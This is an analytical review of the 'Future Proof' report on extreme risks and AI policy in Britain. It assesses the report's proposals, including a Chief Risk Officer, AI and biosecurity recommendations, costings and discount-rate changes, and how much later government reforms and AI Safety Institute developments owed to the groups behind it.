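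The proposal deals reasonably well with silos, especially as the first-line units would sit inside ordinary departments, but authority is a harder problem. A company's risk officer can appeal to a board that has power over the managers. The British risk officer would be an official trying to hold ministers to account while reporting to another official, and a minister could probably ignore unwelcome advice unless the Prime Minister backed it. If the Institute's head chaired the Oversight Committee, they would also be supervising someone whose work the Institute was supposed to audit, so a parliamentarian would be a better choice.

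Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended CLTR's Chief Risk Officer plan to leaders around the world. Ord and his co-authors hoped other countries would appoint risk officers too, who could meet every year to compare their assessments. They also wanted governments to commit a fixed share of GDP to managing extreme risks, as NATO members do for defence, and to negotiate a treaty on risks to the future of humanity.

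### Artificial intelligence

The AI section sorts the risks into three kinds. Misuse includes making realistic fake videos for political disruption. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They become more serious as AI enters energy systems and other critical services. Structural risks come from AI's wider effects on society, which could entrench discrimination, cause rapid unemployment or concentrate power in a few companies and states.

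These examples are far less severe than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and Ord and colleagues do little to explain how they would lead to one. They are clearer about future systems, arguing that a human-level AI whose goals did not match human values would be an extreme risk in itself. They cite a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2040.

They made five recommendations specifically on AI:

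1. Build up the government's ability to track AI progress and anticipate its effects, at £600,000 a year.
2. Bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service through a scheme like TechCongress, an American fellowship programme, at £1.5 million a year. Departments would also create specialist posts and train existing staff.
3. Keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same. Britain would also promise not to carry out cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
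4. Test the safety and security of computer and AI systems throughout their lives, from development to retirement, at £200,000 a year. Friendly hackers would try to break into them.
5. Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

The last item affects what any rule on autonomous weapons would cover. The ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in research or development could do that, so a ban using this definition would not have banned any weapon. The third item has the most direct connection to a global catastrophe, since a mistake by an automated system could contribute to an accidental nuclear launch. "Future Proof" did not give a cost for this item.

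The largest AI proposal, in the section on research funding, was a "compute fund" that would spend about £35 million a year on computing power for researchers, because many advances in AI relied on more of it than universities and charities could afford. It would be free or subsidised for safety researchers and for people working on medical diagnosis, energy use and other socially beneficial applications. The fund would also support audits of commercial systems and open-source alternatives to them. Much of the money could therefore have gone to useful work with little connection to extreme risk. Open-source models might also have made misuse easier, which the proposal does not address.

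A separate recommendation asked for more money for AI safety research, without saying how much. It named four areas:

- Alignment research would look for ways to train systems to do what people intend.
- Robustness research would try to make systems behave properly in unfamiliar conditions or when someone is trying to fool them.
- Interpretability research would examine a system's internal workings to see why it behaves as it does and how it might fail.
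- Assurance research would develop ways to show that a system is reliable enough for high-stakes use, since traditional methods generally do not work for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

Ord and colleagues also proposed a Defence Software Safety Authority, costing £5 million a year, to regulate military systems that use AI and autonomy. It would be a new branch of the Defence Safety Authority, which already had branches for explosives, medical services and nuclear safety. Senior officials would be responsible for errors in how the armed forces bought such systems.

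### Biosecurity and the cost of the package

On biosecurity, "Future Proof" mainly proposed that one body prepare for every kind of biological threat, including laboratory leaks and engineered weapons. A leadership council and a liaison officer would improve contact between scientists and the security services. A £3 million prize would reward software for clinical metagenomics, a method that sequences all the DNA in a patient's sample and can detect an unknown pathogen in the first few cases. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

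| Recommendation | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Compute fund | £35 million |
| Three lines of defence, Chief Risk Officer and better risk assessment | £8.3 million |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | £5 million |
| AI experts in government | £1.5 million |
| One body for all biological threats | £1 million |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer | £1 million |
| Permanent red team to run disaster exercises | £0.8 million |
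| Tracking AI progress | £0.6 million |
| Lifetime testing of computer and AI systems | £0.2 million |
| **Total** | **£53.4 million** |

The prize would be a one-off payment on top of this. Nearly four-fifths of the annual total is for AI, if the defence authority counts as AI spending, and less than 4% is for biosecurity, although Ord and colleagues thought government neglected biosecurity more than AI. The difference probably reflects cost more than priorities, since computing power is much more expensive than a liaison officer. Without the compute fund, the annual total would be £18.4 million.

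"Future Proof" gives no cost for nine of its 19 recommendations. Some of these, such as the new definition of autonomous weapons, would need little money. But research on AI safety and biosecurity, also among the nine, could easily cost more than everything in the table, so the £53.4 million total is best read as a minimum.

Even so, a rough calculation supports the insurance argument. A year's spending of £53.4 million would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a £339 billion loss by about 1 in 6,000. Ord and his co-authors did not estimate how much their measures would reduce any risk, but this threshold is low enough that the package as a whole was probably worth funding, though this is little evidence that each item was.

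### The discount rate

One of the uncosted proposals could have affected decisions across the whole of government. The Treasury's Green Book tells officials how to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. They reduce each future amount by a discount rate, which was then 3.5% a year. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February 2026, shows how the Treasury arrived at this figure:

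- 0.5% is for pure time preference, society's impatience to have benefits sooner.
- 1% is for catastrophic risk, an allowance for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out.
- 2% is for the wealth effect. If people become richer, an extra pound will be worth less to them.

Ord and colleagues wanted to set pure time preference at zero. A higher rate would conflict with the longtermist view that a person's welfare counts equally whenever they live. The other two parts of the discount rate do not conflict with that view in the same way.

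At a discount rate of 3.5%, a £1 million benefit from a flood barrier in 30 years is worth about £356,000 today (£1 million divided by 1.035 to the power of 30). Removing pure time preference lowers the rate to 3% and raises the value to about £412,000, an increase of 16%. The difference grows over longer periods. Under the Treasury's rates, which fall after 30 years and again after 75, £1 million in 100 years is worth about £51,000 with pure time preference and £77,000 without it. The Treasury already told officials to try both calculations for projects lasting more than 50 years.

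"Future Proof" also proposed that the discount rate fall faster in the long run, and that the Green Book state that its formula does not work for major disasters. The wealth effect is based on the assumption that people will be richer in future. After a catastrophe they might be much poorer, and whatever protected them would then be worth more.

The discount rate is now 3%. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the October 2026 Budget, according to University of York (2026). It followed an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which reached the same figure by different reasoning. The review kept pure time preference at 0.5% and recommended dropping the alternative calculation that excludes it. At 0.5%, a benefit in 30 years still counts for about 14% less simply because it comes later.

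Their figure was lower mainly because they expected slower economic growth and allowed for rare economic disasters. This gave a rate of just under 2%, which they rounded up after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. They then added 1 percentage point because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy.

Freeman and Groom came closer to CLTR's argument on disasters. They recommended a special discount rate of 1.5% for projects that are most valuable when society is doing badly, and gave pandemic preparedness as an example. At that rate, a £1 million benefit in 30 years is worth about £640,000 today.

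## What changed in extreme-risk and AI policy, and how much the groups caused

The APPG for Future Generations had its most traceable success in spring 2020, a year before "Future Proof" appeared. Martin Rees and 16 other members of the group asked the House of Lords for a special committee on how Britain prepares for future risks, and the Lords agreed in April. It was one of three such committees the Lords created that year. The APPG thought a general inquiry into risk management was unlikely to have happened otherwise, because nobody else was asking for one and most attention was on pandemics. The group had an interest in believing this, but the link between its request and the committee is unusually clear.

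### The Lords committee and the government's answer

The committee began work in October 2020 under Lord Arbuthnot. Rees sat on it, as did Des Browne, who endorsed "Future Proof". Oliver Letwin, who also endorsed the report, and Cassidy Nelson, who worked on its biosecurity section, gave evidence. In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, Whittlestone and Hobson proposed a way to define and classify extreme risks. The network got a good hearing, but most of the committee's 85 witnesses had no obvious connection with it.

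The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Its members had read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment and thought that much of it could safely be made public. The chair of a partnership of public bodies that reviews natural hazards also told them that some of its agencies lacked the clearance to see everything they were supposed to review.

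The assessment looked only two years ahead, which made unlikely or slow-moving risks seem less important than they were. The committee wanted a five-year horizon, with a further 15-year assessment for the most serious, unlikely and chronic risks. It also wanted officials to consider several scenarios when one "reasonable worst case" was not enough, and to measure how vulnerable the country was as well as how likely the event was.

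The Lords' main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. "Future Proof", by Ord and colleagues, used the same job title but put the officer inside government and gave the auditing to a separate institute. The Lords put both jobs in one body at arm's length from ministers. That would make the risk officer more independent, but the office would audit departments against standards it had set itself.

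The committee also used "extreme risk" much more broadly than "Future Proof" did, to include national and regional events. One of the committee's case studies is the Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire, where a damaged spillway forced about 1,500 people out of their homes in 2019.

The *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted many of the recommendations and rejected two outright. The government agreed to assess some risks over periods of up to five years, but kept a two-year period for many malicious threats because longer forecasts were too uncertain. It promised only "further consideration" of the Chief Risk Officer and the new office. Ministers worried that a new overseer might weaken the accountability of the people directly responsible for each risk. The concern is fair, since officials may take less care if they think someone else is watching. The three lines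 of defence are meant to address this by leaving each risk with the department that owns it.

### The review of the risk assessment

The secretariat claimed a second success in March 2021, when the Integrated Review committed the government to reviewing its approach to risk assessment. Hilton and Baylon had written a paper on risk management the year before, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Brian and Hilton offer several pieces of evidence that it mattered:

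- Cabinet Office staff sent an email in November 2020 that privately promised a review of the methodology.
- Two senior civil servants working on the subject came to the paper's launch in February 2021.
- The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton, and told him that his work had contributed to the Integrated Review.

The letter is the best of these, though it concerns the Integrated Review as a whole. Officials made the promise three months before the launch, so the launch can't have prompted it.

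There is good evidence that officials wanted a review anyway. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the Lords committee that finding some independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". The government later wrote that it had identified many of the committee's improvements separately, through its own exercises and a National Audit Office report. That account may be self-serving, but after Covid-19 it is very likely that someone in the Cabinet Office wanted to look at the methodology again. The paper probably helped to shape a review that was already likely.

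CLTR's influence on policy language is easier to see. According to Brian and Hilton, when the Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt launched the consultation on a national resilience strategy in 2021, she mentioned CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute and borrowed central themes from "Future Proof". Brian and Hilton doubted that the APPG itself had much to do with it.

### The Resilience Framework and the Covid-19 Inquiry

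In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its emergency work between a Resilience Directorate, for preparation, and a COBR Unit, for crises. The UK Government (2023) said the change gave both tasks more stability and capacity. The strategy Mordaunt had promised appeared in December 2022 as a Resilience Framework.

The Framework created a Head of Resilience, who would guide best practice and "encourage adherence" to standards, according to the UK Government's summary. This role was much weaker than the proposed Chief Risk Officer, who could have assigned risks to ministers. The Framework also introduced an annual statement to Parliament and confirmed that the 2022 risk assessment had used a longer timescale and multiple scenarios.

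The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* welcomed most of this but pointed out that the Chief Risk Officer and the three lines of defence were missing. CLTR wanted a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, because five years was too short to capture them all. James Ginns of CLTR repeated the complaint about governance to MPs and peers in March 2023 (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *UK Resilience*, 2023).

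Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, had similar doubts. He noted that the new resilience director reported to two officials and might struggle to get more senior people in other departments to listen. He was attracted to Letwin's idea of a National Resilience Act, with a permanent committee modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which has a legal duty to advise on and monitor climate policy.

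The strongest support for an independent body came from outside the movement. In July 2024 Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its *Module 1 Report*, which called for a statutory body to advise governments across the UK and assess how ready they were. In her statement on the report, she described this as the most important of her ten recommendations. She wanted an interim version within a year.

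In its January 2025 reply, the UK Government accepted that independent advice was essential but did not commit to creating the body. It promised eight standing groups of experts, each with an independent chair, to challenge the risk assessment. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, described this as avoiding the Inquiry's recommendation. Hallett responded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), where she complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action".

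Hallett and CLTR disagreed about who should be responsible for preparing for the largest emergencies. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to take over, because a single department could not direct the rest of government. "Future Proof" would have left each risk with a department and added oversight. Ministers chose something nearer to CLTR's arrangement, but without the strong overseer. They kept lead departments for smaller emergencies and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in catastrophic ones, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

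A Resilience Action Plan followed in July 2025. By March 2026 officials had drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who would take decisions, according to the UK Government's response to the inquiry's second report.

| Proposal in "Future Proof" | Outcome | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-term risk assessment with outside challenge | Partly adopted | Five-year horizon for some risks, eight expert groups promised |
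| A unit responsible for each risk | Partly adopted | Lead departments kept, clearer ownership promised |
| Office of Risk Management | Partly adopted | Resilience Directorate with weaker powers |
| Chief Risk Officer | Not adopted | Head of Resilience without statutory powers |
| Independent institute answering to Parliament | Not adopted | Need for independent advice accepted, but no commitment to a statutory body |
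| Permanent red team | Partly adopted | Promise to strengthen red-teaming at the centre |

The government adopted changes to its methods much more readily than changes that would let outsiders judge its work. Letwin, the Lords committee and Hallett all wanted an independent body, so the failure of that proposal doesn't show that CLTR argued for it badly. Their agreement also makes it harder to credit CLTR with any progress.

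### Artificial intelligence

AI policy moved much further towards what "Future Proof" had recommended. In its National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, three months after "Future Proof", the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. Ord and colleagues had asked for a stronger commitment, to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether.

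From 2023 the government also paid for an AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million, more than the proposed compute fund would have cost over six years. The resource supports AI research in general, so it is only loosely comparable to a fund that would have given safety researchers free or subsidised computing power.

The biggest change was the AI Safety Institute. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. "Future Proof" had recommended spending £600,000 a year on tracking AI progress and £1.5 million on bringing experts into government. The institute does both on a far larger scale, and also tests advanced models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legal requirements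 for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill had followed by the end of 2025. CLTR had not recommended a general AI law.

These similarities are weak evidence of influence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the proposals but before most of the spending, and many governments started to worry about advanced AI at about the same time. A British government would probably have wanted some kind of expert body even without "Future Proof".

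The careers of the people who worked on its AI section are better evidence. Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung worked on AI policy in the Cabinet Office on secondment. Jess Whittlestone moved from CSER to lead AI policy at CLTR. People inside government can influence its decisions every week, which a report cannot. But few people had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI before 2023, so when the government suddenly wanted that expertise, it was bound to hire some of them. The network's main contribution may have been to train these people before the government wanted to hire them.

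The government has made less progress on AI in the public National Risk Register. Hilton, again posting as weeatquince, found in December 2025 that the register still left out AI risk, although the government discussed AI in its analysis of chronic risks and its National Security Strategy.

### Scoring the impact

Unlike most campaign groups, the secretariat tried to quantify its influence. Brian and Hilton gave themselves 85% for attribution and 67% for counterfactual impact on the review of risk assessment, and 95% on both measures for the Scottish promise of a future generations law.

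Hilton's later review defines the two scores. Attribution is the group's share of the useful work that outside organisations did to bring about a change, so the shares add up to 100%. Counterfactual impact is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. Counterfactual scores can add up to far more than 100%, because if ten groups each took a necessary step, all ten could claim full counterfactual impact.

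Multiplying the scores would therefore be a mistake, because the result (85% × 67% = 57%) is neither a share of the credit nor a probability. A donor who wants to know what difference the group made needs only the counterfactual score. Attribution also covers only outside work, leaving out civil servants and ministers, so a group could score 85% on a reform that officials had largely designed.

Brian and Hilton saw part of this problem. Before writing the risk paper, they would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at less than 10%. They raised it to about a third because success had come so easily that they suspected the government already had similar plans. An estimate of 50% or higher would be easier to defend, given what Hargreaves and the government's response reveal about those plans.

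The Scottish score also looks too high. Charities were already campaigning on sustainable development, and the SNP adopted their name for the bill. The manifesto might well have included a promise of this kind without the APPG, though perhaps without the emphasis on long-term consequences.

The claim about cost has similar problems. The secretariat spent £101,500 between March 2019 and June 2021. Divided by three successes (the Lords committee, the risk review and the Scottish promise), that is about £34,000 each, which Brian and Hilton round to £35,000. But the staff accepted low pay. The APPG for Future Generations estimated that the first fifteen months would have cost about £80,000, instead of £38,000, at the pay staff could have earned elsewhere. That would raise the average to roughly £48,000 per success.

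The three successes are also unequal and overlap. A committee is a means of changing policy, and Hilton's later review counts it and the risk review as a single impact. The Scottish Parliament voted down the bill for a commissioner in January 2026. That leaves one real change for £101,500. With a 67% chance that this change depended on the APPG, the cost is about £151,000 for each change the group could expect to cause. If the chance were 50%, the cost would be £203,000.

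The £203,000 would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of another £339 billion loss by about one in 1.7 million. The APPG may therefore have been a very good use of money, even though it scored itself too generously. Giving What We Can's *APPG for Future Generations* reports that Founders Pledge thought so and found a "concrete preliminary impact" on policy, but both organisations have close ties to effective altruism.

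### Hilton's second look

In December 2025 Hilton went back to see what had become of these successes. He found incremental change:

- Risk identification had improved noticeably. The public register was more detailed, relied less on a single worst case and looked at some risks over five years.
- Accountability had barely improved. The Head of Resilience had no statutory powers, and he found no sign that the government had opened the risk assessment to outside challenge as it had promised in 2023.
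- Resilience had improved a little, mainly through the Framework and better local planning.
- Spending rules had not changed, though the Treasury has since cut its discount rate.

He lowered his importance rating for the risk changes from high to medium, and for the Scottish promise from medium to low. He also lowered his attribution score for the risk changes to 50%, because CLTR and others had pressed the government to act. His attribution score for Scotland fell to 45%, because other organisations had kept up the pressure there. He left the counterfactual scores at 67% and 95%.

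The revision deserves some trust, because Hilton was lowering the score he had given his own work. But keeping the Scottish counterfactual at 95% makes sense only as a score for the 2021 promise, since there is no legislation. Hilton concluded that a government commitment is not yet a policy change, and that work on more specific risks might have achieved more.

### A narrow group?

In September 2023 Politico reported that people and organisations linked to effective altruism had become influential in Rishi Sunak's AI policy, and that some researchers feared this was drawing attention away from present harms. Concern about donors' influence is reasonable, because a few foundations paid for much of the research, the think tank and the parliamentary secretariat, and so had a large say in which risks had full-time advocates.

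Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, made a deeper criticism in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". They argued that the field rested on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, in which the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of a vast and technologically advanced future. They also objected that a small group of similar people was deciding what counted as a risk to everyone and which dangers mattered most. They wanted a wider range of researchers and more democratic ways of making those decisions.

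In the groups' defence, the APPG publicly named its donors in its impact reports, and its members came from all the main parties. Many of the APPG's ideas also had support from people outside the movement, such as Hallett and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who told the Lords committee that the risk assessment needed a red team.

Cremer and Kemp object that too narrow a range of people define extreme risk, and openness about money doesn't answer that. A better reply is that the Lords committee, which Rees and his colleagues had asked for, listened to them but then defined extreme risk broadly enough to include a reservoir in Derbyshire. The criticism is stronger for AI, where the network's influence came largely through appointments. Ministers and officials can hire advisers without asking Parliament, so nobody outside government had the same chance to widen the definition.
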